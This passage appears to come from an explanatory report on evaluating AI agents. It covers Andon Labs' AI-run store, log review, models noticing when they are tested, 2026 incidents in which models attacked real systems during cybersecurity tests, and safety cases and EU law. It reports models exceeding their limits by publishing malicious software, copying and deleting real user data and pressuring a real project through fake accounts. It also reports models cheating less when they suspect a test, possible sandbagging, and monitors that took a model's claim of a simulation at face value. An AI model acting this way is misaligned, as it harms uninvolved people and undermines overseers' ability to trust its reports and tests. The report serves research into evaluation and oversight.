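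Andon Labs then tried a full-size store. It signed a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 and a company credit card to Luna, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna named the store Andon Market, chose books, candles and games to sell, and hired staff. People helped with permits. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), Luna forgot to schedule anyone for the opening day in April and had to find a worker at the last minute.

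*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how Luna handled an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It gave warnings and arranged training but took no further action. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon Labs itself employs the staff, with guaranteed pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends only on an AI's judgement.

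An agent called Mona manages the company's café in Stockholm. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs for the kitchen, which has no stove. When the staff pointed this out, Mona suggested using a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded.

A simulated shop such as Vending-Bench would be unlikely to reveal either problem. Its designers would have had to think of the missing stove, and it has no employees who can be late. Real businesses can reveal kinds of failure that nobody has put into a simulator. Andon Labs used its vending machines this way when it designed Vending-Bench 2.

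The store is much less useful for measuring how good a manager Luna is. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian report that draws on Bloomberg, says the store had lost about $13,000 in its early weeks and Luna estimated it needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. Rent alone costs about $250 a day. The store was still unprofitable in August, and Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a September report that found no customers there. Luna's choices may have caused the losses, but so could a poor location or high rent. Andon Labs can't rerun the store with a human manager or a newer model, as it could with a simulated store.

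Publicity also makes the evidence harder to interpret. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the store beyond marketing Andon Labs. A colleague confirmed the dismissal to Pirate Wires, an online publication, so it did happen, but the headlines about an AI firing a human left out how much people had prompted it. Readers of an online forum had already asked for logs that separated human decisions from Luna's. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice, replies that most daily decisions happen without human input. Luna's own summary is weak evidence for this, especially since Luna forgot one of its policies.

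### Reading the logs

A log records what the harness showed the model, what the model wrote, which tools it used, and what the tools returned. The logs of a long trial can run to hundreds of millions of tokens. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years, to read 100 million tokens.

Evaluators have to choose which parts of a log to read. They can ask a language model to search for particular kinds of behaviour, such as invented data, and then read the passages it flags. They can also compare the log with other records. In the research trial, the team compared each agent's planned timetable with what it did, and found that 42 planned hours of exploration had become 5. They also read the code the agents had saved. The team spent more than a hundred hours on the logs, according to its summary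 of the study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

This work showed how the agents had behaved, which the reviewers' scores could not. The team found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their papers look better. In five cases a sub-agent reported false results, and the main agent caught the error each time. One agent saved an access token, a kind of password, in its project files, where anyone with access to the files could have used it.

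Reviewers can't be sure they have found everything of interest in a log, however much of it they read. The app trial was fairly simple, yet reviewers didn't notice the invented phone number until a later round. A search finds mainly what somebody thought to look for, and a language model may miss examples even of that. The log is also not enough to establish why an agent behaved as it did. In the research study, the co-authors read the same evidence and disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity, used poor judgement or became stuck on their first approach.

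Evaluators could estimate how many errors they have missed by having two readers search independently. Suppose the first reader finds 10 errors, the second finds 8, and 4 errors are found by both. The second reader found 4 of the first reader's 10, or 40%. If the second reader finds 40% of all errors, the 8 they found imply a total of about 20. The readers found 14 different errors between them, so about 6 remain. The true number is probably higher, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot.

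Publishing the logs lets more people search them. The CRUX team released the logs from the app trial but withheld the detailed logs for one of the two research questions because the original paper was still unpublished. Reading logs after a trial is also too late to prevent harm. In AI Village, a project that gives groups of agents open-ended goals, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Kapoor and colleagues recommend having a second agent watch the first and flag problems as they occur.

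### Small samples, human help and a changing internet

There are arguably too few of these trials to support a general conclusion. Kapoor and colleagues agree that the trials can't rank models, because the same agent may vary more between runs than two agents differ from each other. They argue that the purpose is to show what agents can do under good conditions, giving companies and governments time to prepare before the ability becomes cheap and common.

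That reply works much better for successes than for failures. The app trial showed that an agent could get through Apple's process, and a hundred failed attempts would not have changed that. But an agent with a 78% chance of writing an acceptable paper would still fail twice in a row about 5% of the time. Two rejections are therefore weak evidence that agents "can't yet" do open-ended research. How far the papers fell short and the similar mistakes in the repeat are better evidence, but only about the models and harnesses tested, and the team calls its findings tentative.

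Human help makes successes harder to interpret. In another trial that Kapoor and colleagues surveyed, two coding agents tried to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Working alone, both failed and resorted to shortcuts that only looked like solutions. With human guidance, one of them, Claude Code, succeeded. That result is fair evidence of what a person and an agent can do together, but crediting it to the agent alone would be misleading.

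Evaluators can reduce the confusion by recording when, why and how people helped. As with CAPTCHAs, the intended use still determines which interventions count against the agent. The CRUX team reasonably excused the agent when its harness crashed, but a company using the same harness would have to pay someone to restart it.

Real-world trials usually cannot be repeated exactly. Apple can change its review process, and a research question loses its value as a test once the answer is public. Solutions and hints also accumulate online, so an agent that succeeds next year may have found a description of an earlier attempt. Using questions from new unpublished papers would keep the method usable, but a higher score could then mean a better agent or an easier question. Running both an old model and a new one on each new question would help to distinguish these explanations, but would roughly double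 the cost.

The only account of a trial often comes from the people who ran it, with little independent checking. A company also has more reason to publicise a working compiler than a failed one, so a series of impressive reports doesn't show how often agents succeed. Announcing trials before they start and publishing every result would make them more credible as early warnings.

The samples are small because the tasks are long and expensive, but a business with short tasks can avoid this problem. The online shop could let its agent answer real customers for half a month, or about 500 cases at 1,000 a month, while a member of staff approved each refund. If none failed, the shop could claim a failure rate below about 0.6% under those conditions. The trial might also turn up a kind of case nobody had listed, such as the hotel with 300 lamps, and the shop could then add it to its simulator.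 If staff corrected any of the agent's mistakes before customers saw them, the shop would have to count those as failures when deciding whether to let the agent work alone at night.

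## What the system believes about whether it is being tested

During the shop's trial, staff approve every refund. If the agent works out that it is on trial, it may check orders more carefully than it will when working alone, and the shop will underestimate its failure rate. After a test full of invented customers, the agent may also assume that a real customer is invented and be careless with her money.

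Researchers can't observe a model's beliefs directly, so they infer them from what the model writes, what it does and, with more uncertainty, patterns in its internal activity. In 2026 Anthropic had to revise its account of several serious incidents because it had relied too heavily on its models' stated beliefs.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

Researchers can show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.2 to check the realism of its replayed conversations. The model labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with almost 100% for traditional evaluations such as SWE-bench. The rate for real conversations is a necessary baseline, because a model that labels some replays as tests may label real conversations as tests just as often.

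This method shows whether a model can recognise a test when asked, but not whether it considers the question while working. The answers also depend on the question's wording. Anthropic found in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that models often gave different answers to "What's going on?" and to a direct question about whether they were connected to the real internet.

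Another method is to search a model's reasoning and replies for remarks about being tested. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used it in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, a study at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. With reasoning switched on, two models from 2025, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.1% and 36.3% of cases respectively. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. The two studies may have used different scenarios, so the figures don't measure the size of the increase. OpenAI's system card, quoted by Mowshowitz, reports a similar change, with GPT-6.2 Astra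 showing more signs of awareness of being tested than GPT-6 Astra.

A search of this kind misses any suspicion the model doesn't write down. The count can also depend on how the test works. In AISI's tests, a second model plays the user and the tools, and it can rewind the conversation and try a different approach. It often does so after the model under test voices suspicion. Counting only the final version of each conversation would leave out many of these cases, so Souly and colleagues report separate figures for the final version, any version and the average.

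Anthropic looks for unspoken awareness with interpretability tools, which try to translate a model's internal activity into words. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the tools indicated that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports figures between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. These readings are less certain than written remarks because the tools can produce false explanations.

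Researchers can measure how much awareness changes behaviour by changing a cue and leaving the rest of the task the same. None of the methods above measures this. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a honeypot, a test that offers a tempting way to misbehave, and added one line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

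The result comes from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line may also have acted as a hint about what the evaluator wanted. The experiment doesn't show how often Fable 5.2 would have recognised the test unaided.

### What gives a test away

A model can recognise a test from the environment, such as a tool that returns implausible results, or from the task itself. To separate the two, Souly and colleagues summarised what AISI staff had asked for in records of their Claude Code use, and had a simulator recreate those ordinary tasks. They then asked models to pick out the simulated session from a pair. Most did worse than chance, and the best, the pre-release Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

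The same simulator was less convincing when it ran AISI's alignment tests. In these, the model worked as a research assistant inside an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. Every model that made the comparison could tell these sessions from real use more easily. A better simulator can't fully solve this, because few real users set such tasks. Souly and colleagues point out that such suspicion does no harm if the same task would seem equally suspicious in real use. For example, a customer who demands £5,000 for a lamp may look like a test even if she is real.

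The study found no sabotage by any of its four models. The researchers caution that their scenarios would not have revealed a model that sabotages research only when it is very confident that nobody will catch it.

Girit, Hariharan and Shor looked for such giveaways on a larger scale in *Measuring alignment eval tells*, a note METR published in November 2026. They had AI agents explore 19 alignment evaluations and 36 capability evaluations. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two types of evaluation apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a honeypot. This is a different skill from telling a test from real use, since a capability evaluation is also a test. But it still makes alignment results unreliable if a model behaves better whenever it recognises that someone is checking its behaviour.

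### How awareness changes a result

The size of the distortion depends on how often the model suspects a test and how much its behaviour changes when it does. Let a be the share of test cases in which it suspects a test and b the share of real cases in which it does. Let m₁ be its rate of misbehaviour when it suspects a test and m₀ its rate when it doesn't. If the suspicious cases are otherwise like the rest, the test understates misbehaviour in use by

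(a − b) × (m₀ − m₁).

Suppose the shop's agent suspects a test in 80% of test cases and 5% of real ones, and mishandles 1% of cases when suspicious and 5% when not. The test will show a failure rate of 1.8%, but the rate in use will be 4.8%. If suspicion didn't change how often the agent made mistakes, the test would be accurate even if the agent always suspected it was being tested. This is why cheema objects that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without one, an awareness figure such as 43% doesn't show whether the test results are seriously distorted or not distorted at all.

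A difference between the transcripts in which the system suspects a test and the others may not be an effect of the suspicion, because the cases that look most artificial may also be the most tempting ones. Adding or removing a cue at random avoids this problem.

Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, describes models that often reason about oversight and what an evaluator might want. These models obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that this is partly because of what a model thinks the test is measuring. For example, a model that thinks a test measures persistence might continue despite a warning that it would obey in real use. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models, but not for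 predicting how often they would obey warnings in real use.

### When a model takes the real world for a simulation

In 2026, several cybersecurity tests reached the systems of uninvolved people and organisations. Four of the incidents involved Anthropic's models in exercises built by an outside partner. The agent had to find a piece of secret text on a fictional company's computer. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the partner's environment left the internet open. The instructions also didn't say which systems the agent was allowed to attack.

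AISI's July incident was different because the internet access was deliberate. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it tests models under permissive conditions, with some safety filters off, to learn what they can do. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had set up the tasks incorrectly, so they had no apparent solution. AISI also hadn't told the models to avoid manipulating people, because it believed alignment-trained models didn't need the instruction. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports a total of 19 unsanctioned actions by Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI knows of no resulting harm.

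| Model and tester | Declared boundary | Real boundary | What the model concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, Anthropic | No internet access | Open internet, by accident | The internet was simulated | Published malicious software and entered a real company's database |
| Internal research model, Anthropic | No internet access | Open internet, by accident | The internet was a sealed replica | Broke into unrelated systems, then recognised a real company and stopped |
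| Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic | No internet access | Open internet, by accident | The company was real but part of the exercise | Copied the company's user data and deleted records |
| Mythos 5, AISI | Internet access, with some limits unstated | Open internet, by design | The people it targeted were invented | Submitted malicious code to a real project and used fake accounts to press for its approval |

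The remaining Anthropic incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task. Anthropic has not yet studied that one as closely.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake from the others. It knew the company was real, but assumed it had permission to attack because the company shared the fictional target's name and was reachable. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often. Telling it that the company was real would not have helped, because it already knew.

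Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), its first account, treated the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had reached this apparent belief through biased reasoning. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from that model's incident one at a time, without the rest of the transcript, and the copies classified 79% of them as coming from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified such evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. It could recognise the evidence, but seldom did so when that would have meant giving up its plan.

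### What the replays showed

To find out whether the mistaken conclusion caused the attacks, Anthropic restarted the transcript at chosen points, changed the evidence, and let the model continue with simulated tools. Just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it kept acting outside its sandbox in roughly 45% of runs with or without those signs. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet and not part of the exercise stopped it from continuing by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

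Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found a similar gap between words and actions in AISI's incident. They edited the harness's summary of the model's earlier work, adding up to 16 details indicating that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not said, when asked separately, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

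Of the seven models in this experiment, six often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between their answers and their actions depended on the question, and three models showed it clearly when the researchers asked only whether the target was real. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception among the seven, but the researchers think this may be partly because it more often reasoned that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If so, its good result is hard to credit to its general behaviour.

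A model is also more likely to follow a rule it has read recently. Anthropic inserted a reminder that Mythos 5 was allowed to deal only with the systems its task named. The model stopped at once in 90% of runs when the reminder was the latest thing in its context, and in 40% when the model had taken three more turns since the reminder. The runs in the original incidents lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours, so a rule in the opening instructions might have had little effect by the end.

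The internal research model appears to have stopped partly by luck. When Anthropic replayed its run from the point where it recognised a real company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 49% chance (1 − 0.945¹²) of stopping within 120. But if the decisions are closely related, an agent that continues once may never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

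A weakness of all these replays is that they were simulations, so a model that called its surroundings simulated was correct. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the experiment because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the result. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took seriously harmful actions about 30% of the time, and only after stating that nothing was real. Mythos 5 took such actions about 80% of the time. A defender of these models could fairly say that attacking a simulated company in a hacking exercise harms nobody.

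Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault. The incidents support this recommendation, since Mythos 5 wrongly described the real internet as simulated. Such statements can also mislead monitors. Anthropic tried new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, but they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's explanation that the environment was simulated.

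Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to the lack of a barrier between its tests and the internet. Its October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, describes further unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called their impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension protects outsiders regardless of what a model infers about its surroundings. But tests involving the web now need an imitation of it, which a model may recognise as fake.

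### What a system can do and how it tends to behave

A system's awareness that it is being tested matters less when an evaluator wants to know what it can do than when they want to know how it tends to behave. Mythos 5 got into a real company's database, so it can do that, whatever it believed the database was. But if the shop wants to know how often its agent will make promises it can't keep, the agent has to behave in the test as it will with real customers.

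The exception is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. A model that recognises a test of a dangerous ability might fail on purpose. Redwood Research argues that current tests of whether models can covertly undermine their own assessments are weak, both because models may sandbag and because evaluators may not have got them to show their full ability. A model's failure in such a test is therefore poor evidence that it lacks the ability.

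### Realism or disclosure

Evaluators disagree about whether to hide a test better or tell the agent about it. Souly and colleagues tried to hide theirs by copying Claude Code's tools and message formats into their simulator. Sonnet 4.5 judged the new transcripts less test-like than the old ones in 74% of comparisons. Replaying recorded conversations is even more realistic, because real people wrote the messages.

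This work has to continue as models change. OpenAI warns that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, and that inconsistent tool results can reveal even a replay of real work as a test. Convincing simulations might also make a model more likely to mistake the real internet for a simulation, since it has already seen many imitations. This is only a possibility, as Anthropic searched the training of its recent models for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause.

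Kapoor and colleagues told the agent in their app trial that it was taking part in an evaluation. Disclosure lets an evaluator state the rules plainly without maintaining a pretence. It suited this trial, which was meant to find out whether an agent could publish an app at all, but it could spoil a test of an agent's tendencies. Telling Fable 5.2 in one sentence that it was being tested removed about four-fifths of the cheating that the test was meant to measure.

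Disclosure also helps only if it is true. Anthropic's models received a description of their surroundings, but the part about the internet was false. Telling an agent what it may interact with is safer than telling it what is real, because those limits still hold if the evaluator is wrong about the network. Anthropic's guidelines for Claude take a similar approach. The model may say that it suspects a test, but it should behave as if the consequences may be real.

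An agent also needs a legitimate way to give up. When Anthropic changed the internal research model's instructions to let it end a broken task without penalty, the model ended the task in every replay within four turns of finding that its target had gone offline. In the original run, the model did not have this option and looked for another target.

The choice between realism and disclosure needn't be the same for every test. If an agent can reach real people or systems, the evaluator should state the agent's limits openly and enforce them outside the model, even if this makes the test easier to recognise. In a closed sandbox, where a mistake harms nobody, the evaluator can put more effort into realism. The evaluator can also run the same cases with and without a sentence that discloses the test. If the results differ greatly and the agent sometimes recognises the test without being told,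 the undisclosed results may be too favourable as well.

The shop can avoid much of the problem in its live trial because the customers are real. The agent's main clue that it is being tested would be that staff approve each refund. But the agent's tool only requests refunds, so the payment service can return the same "request received" message whether a person or a program makes the final check. The message would be true either way, and the agent could not use it to tell the trial from an ordinary night.

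## From test results to a claim that a system is suitable

Suppose the shop has finished its trial, and the owner wants to let the agent pay refunds without staff approval. The results only show what the agent did in certain cases. The owner needs a suitability claim, which is a statement that a particular system is fit for a particular use under stated conditions. The owner also needs an argument that connects the results to that claim.

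### The steps of the argument

The argument has six steps, and a weakness in any of them can make a good score irrelevant.

1. State the claim, including the version of the system and the decision that depends on it.
2. Name the environment. The shop can use its one-page specification.
3. Show that the tests represent that environment. A random sample of real cases does this better than cases the agent's developer made up.
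4. Show that the scoring captures what matters. If the shop counts a case as resolved when the customer stops writing, an agent that wears people down will score well.
5. Rule out other explanations for the result. For example, staff may have corrected the agent's mistakes during the trial without recording them.
6. State what would withdraw the claim, such as a new model or a rise in complaints.

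*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) offers a framework for checking whether a score supports a claim. It treats validity as a property of the inference someone draws from a test, so the same score can support one claim but not another. The framework has five kinds of validity.

| Validity | Question | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all the relevant cases? | Does it include vouchers, gifts and late parcels? |
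| Criterion | Does the score predict a result that people already trust? | Do agents with higher scores get more real refunds right? |
| Construct | Does the test measure the intended quality? | Does it measure judgement, or only politeness? |
| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | Does it hold for angry customers at night? |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the score? | Will the vendor tune the agent to pass the test? |

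The kinds of validity that matter most depend on the claim. If the shop measures how often the agent applies the returns policy correctly, and claims only that, the main concerns are content and external validity. If it uses a public customer-service benchmark to predict that rate, it also needs criterion validity, meaning evidence that benchmark scores predict it.

A claim that the agent has "good judgement" is harder to support, because judgement is a construct that nobody can measure directly. The evaluator would need to show that the score agrees with other measures of judgement and doesn't depend on something unrelated, such as the length of the replies. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that researchers have not yet set out explicitly how such qualities in AI systems relate to one another and to things people can observe. The shop should therefore avoid the word "judgement" and make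 its claim about refunds.

The framework also helps evaluators use imperfect tests. GPQA, for example, is a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A high score is reasonable evidence that a model can answer similar questions, but weak evidence that it can reason in general. An evaluator can still use the test to support the narrower claim. The framework can't settle every case because its ratings of how well evidence supports a claim are subjective, as Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge.

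### Matching the setup to the claim

OpenAI advises outside evaluators to report whether their setup was meant to find the most a model can do, compare models or test safeguards. To compare two models, the evaluator should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. A test of safeguards should use the strongest credible attack.

The shop's claim doesn't fit any of these categories, because it concerns how the agent usually behaves in one place. OpenAI doesn't settle how outsiders should evaluate models' behavioural tendencies. The test setup should still match the claim, so the shop should test the agent in the harness it will use and with the 5p it will spend on each message.

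OpenAI also wants reports to explain how evaluators checked for other explanations of a score. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 succeeds at tasks about 13 hours long. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers excluded successes that came from exploiting loopholes.

Some explanations for a test result are harder to exclude. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might lead its developer to remove abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, so it didn't appear to be underperforming on purpose. But it showed signs of recognising an alignment evaluation in 52% of these samples and in none of the comparison samples. It may have answered honestly because it detected a test for dishonesty. An evaluator should report these signs along with the score, since the score alone would make the evidence seem stronger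 than it is.

### Judging the model or judging the use

Safety researchers disagree about how much they can learn from assessing a model without knowing where people will use it. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call assessment of the model itself "upstream" and assessment in a particular setting "downstream".

The case for downstream assessment is that the same system can cause different harms in different places. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home it may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers need to limit its force. In a factory the people most at risk may be maintenance workers, who need a way to switch off its autonomy before they approach. Khlaaf argues for assessing each use separately on similar grounds.

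A car-safety standard allows engineers to assess a component for all its possible uses at once, but McDermid and colleagues found this difficult in practice. One of them advised on an electric motor that a manufacturer could fit to each wheel, to the rear axle, or in several other arrangements. Analysing every arrangement was harder than analysing one actual car, and a general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor.

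The acceptable failure rate also depends on the setting. Engineers may require fewer than one unsafe failure in a million hours of operation, while in some tests tens of percent of attempts to get round a model's safeguards have succeeded. Such a model might be acceptable for suggesting lamp colours but not for controlling a syringe pump.

The case for upstream assessment is that some abilities are dangerous in almost any setting. The shop would never test whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, and would be a poor judge of the results if it did. A fault in a widely used model can also affect thousands of businesses at once, so it makes sense for the maker to look for such faults before release.

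Testing by the model's maker and testing in the setting where it is used are both necessary, but they support different claims. A claim that a system is suitable for a setting needs evidence from that setting. The maker's tests can't show, for example, that a shop's agent understands the shop's returns policy, though they can help the evaluator decide what to examine. A successful month in the shop, in turn, doesn't establish that the model is safe for everyone else who uses it.

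McDermid and colleagues suggest adapting a method from chemical engineering, in which assessors use prompts such as "omission", "commission", "too much" and "other than" to think of failures. For the shop, "omission" could mean a missing refund, "commission" an undeserved refund, "too much" an excessive refund, and "other than" a refund to the wrong account. If the maker has found that its model gives in to persistent users, the evaluator should test especially hard for undeserved refunds. McDermid and colleagues consider how to reliably link a model's weaknesses to a system's failures an open research problem.

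They also warn about failures with a shared cause. If the shop adds a second agent to check the first one's refunds, and both use the same model, they may misread the same message in the same way. So the shop can't multiply the two agents' error rates as though their errors were independent.

### Safety cases that include both

In many dangerous industries, companies present the whole argument as a safety case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes a British defence standard that defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale fire.

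The BIG argument ("balanced, integrated and grounded") combines upstream and downstream evidence in four linked parts. One part covers the general-purpose model, including its dangerous abilities and safeguards. Another covers any model that developers have adapted to a particular purpose. A third, on the system, covers hazards in the setting and the controls around the model, such as the shop's payment limit. These three support the fourth, an ethical argument about whether the benefits, risks and limits on people's freedom are fairly distributed. In the shop, one ethical question would be whether customers who write limited English bear most of the mistakes while the owner keeps the savings.

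Habli and colleagues illustrate the links between the parts with a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. Sudden changes in the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure can harm patients. The original model recommended a large change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. Its developers traced this hazard on the ward back to the model's training. They added a measure of dose changes to the model's inputs and penalised large changes during training, which reduced the figure to 8%.

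The shop can't retrain a model it reaches only through the maker's service. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) extends the BIG argument to this situation, setting out upstream and downstream considerations for engineers who build closed models into safety-critical systems. The development of such a model can be too complex for assurance methods built around a single context. The shop has less at stake than these engineers, but it also has to rely more on controls outside the model.

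The system part of the BIG argument also needs evidence about what happens outside the intended setting, such as whether a message in Polish reaches a member of staff.

A later paper, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), criticises safety cases for advanced models that concentrate on the decision to release a finished system. It argues that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not merely because they don't crash in tests. It calls for a safety argument that begins during development and continues until the system goes out of use. This is a reasonable demand of a model's maker, but the shop can't see most of those earlier decisions, so it should compensate with a narrower claim and firmer limits on what the agent can do.

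A safety case can also become a formality. Habli and colleagues cite the review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in 2006, and acknowledge critics who say there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. The value of a safety case depends on whether somebody looks for reasons to reject its claim, so the shop could ask an employee who dislikes the agent to review the case.

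### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires parts of this argument for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and credit assessment. The rail operator's hiring tool would be high-risk, but the shop's refund agent probably isn't.

The European Commission's *Article 9* page sets out the rules on risk management. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must assess the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Before release, it must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has set in advance. This prevents it from seeing a 4% failure rate and then deciding that 5% was acceptable. After release, it must keep reviewing the risks with data from actual use.

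The Act takes the intended purpose partly from the provider's sales materials, according to the European Commission's definitions. A vendor that advertises its hiring tool for every kind of job would struggle to defend a test that covered only railway controllers. Foreseeable misuse means use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. If managers might use the hiring tool to choose whom to dismiss, the provider has to consider that risk even if its instructions forbid that use.

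The Act generally exempts testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, according to the text on ETO AGORA, an archive of AI laws. High-risk systems need a plan for such tests, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61* page explains that participants must first give informed consent. This protects job applicants, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse, so the provider would have to check whether the volunteers represent the people it wants to make a claim about.

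The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* came into force on 27 July 2026 and extended the rules on real-world testing to AI in additional regulated products, such as medical devices. Under *Article 60a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), member states may allow similar tests for another group of products that includes cars and aircraft. If they do, the provider must agree a testing plan with the authorities.

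The same amendment delayed most of the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, notes that the amendment did not roll back anything already in force.

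The makers of general-purpose models have separate duties and can sign a voluntary Code of Practice. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that signatories must identify large-scale risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and develop scenarios for how each could arise in real-world settings. These scenarios should make the makers' assessments more realistic, but they concern harm to society as a whole, so the rail operator would learn little from them about whether its tool ranks applicants fairly.

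### Who has the evidence

No party has all the evidence for a suitability claim. The maker knows how it trained the model, which failures it has found and when it plans to replace the model. The organisation deploying the system knows its own rules, sees the real cases and learns their outcomes. If a vendor supplies the harness, that vendor may have the only complete logs.

Tech Policy Press' *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* argues that the company making a decision should have all the information it needs, and that for important uses lawmakers shouldn't let makers offer their models only through a paid API. Having the model itself would help a hospital that has its own technical team, but a small shop would get more from a fixed version number, a list of known faults and a month's notice before any change.

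The July amendment moves EU law some way in this direction. When a company takes over as provider of a high-risk system, for example by adapting somebody else's product, the original provider has to supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. But this duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, so it could avoid the duty with a sentence in its terms. Another provision requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers, including the supplier of the model, on the information and access they will give it.

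Makers can lack information too. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act doesn't require companies that modify a model to tell its maker, so the maker has to find out another way. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung's *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) explains that such changes can improve a model's abilities or weaken its safety features. The maker's test results may then no longer describe the model in use.

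### Keeping the claim true after release

A claim can become false without anyone changing the agent. Customers may start sending different kinds of requests, or a courier may change how it reports deliveries. The shop needs to check whether the conditions in the claim still hold, as well as count mistakes.

Code can monitor some conditions continuously, such as the age of the delivery data and the version of the model. But if the agent overlooks an injury, the case never reaches the staff who handle injuries. They therefore need to read a random sample of the cases the agent handled alone, as well as the ones it passed on.

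The size of the sample affects how small a decline the shop can detect. Suppose staff read 100 random cases a month and suspend the agent if they find three or more mistakes. If the agent fails in 0.6% of cases, they will suspend it in about 2% of months. If the failure rate rises to 5%, they will suspend it in 88% of months. But if the rate rises to 2%, they will suspend it in only 32% of months, so a moderate decline could continue for months. To detect smaller declines, the shop can combine several months of results or read more cases, especially after a change.

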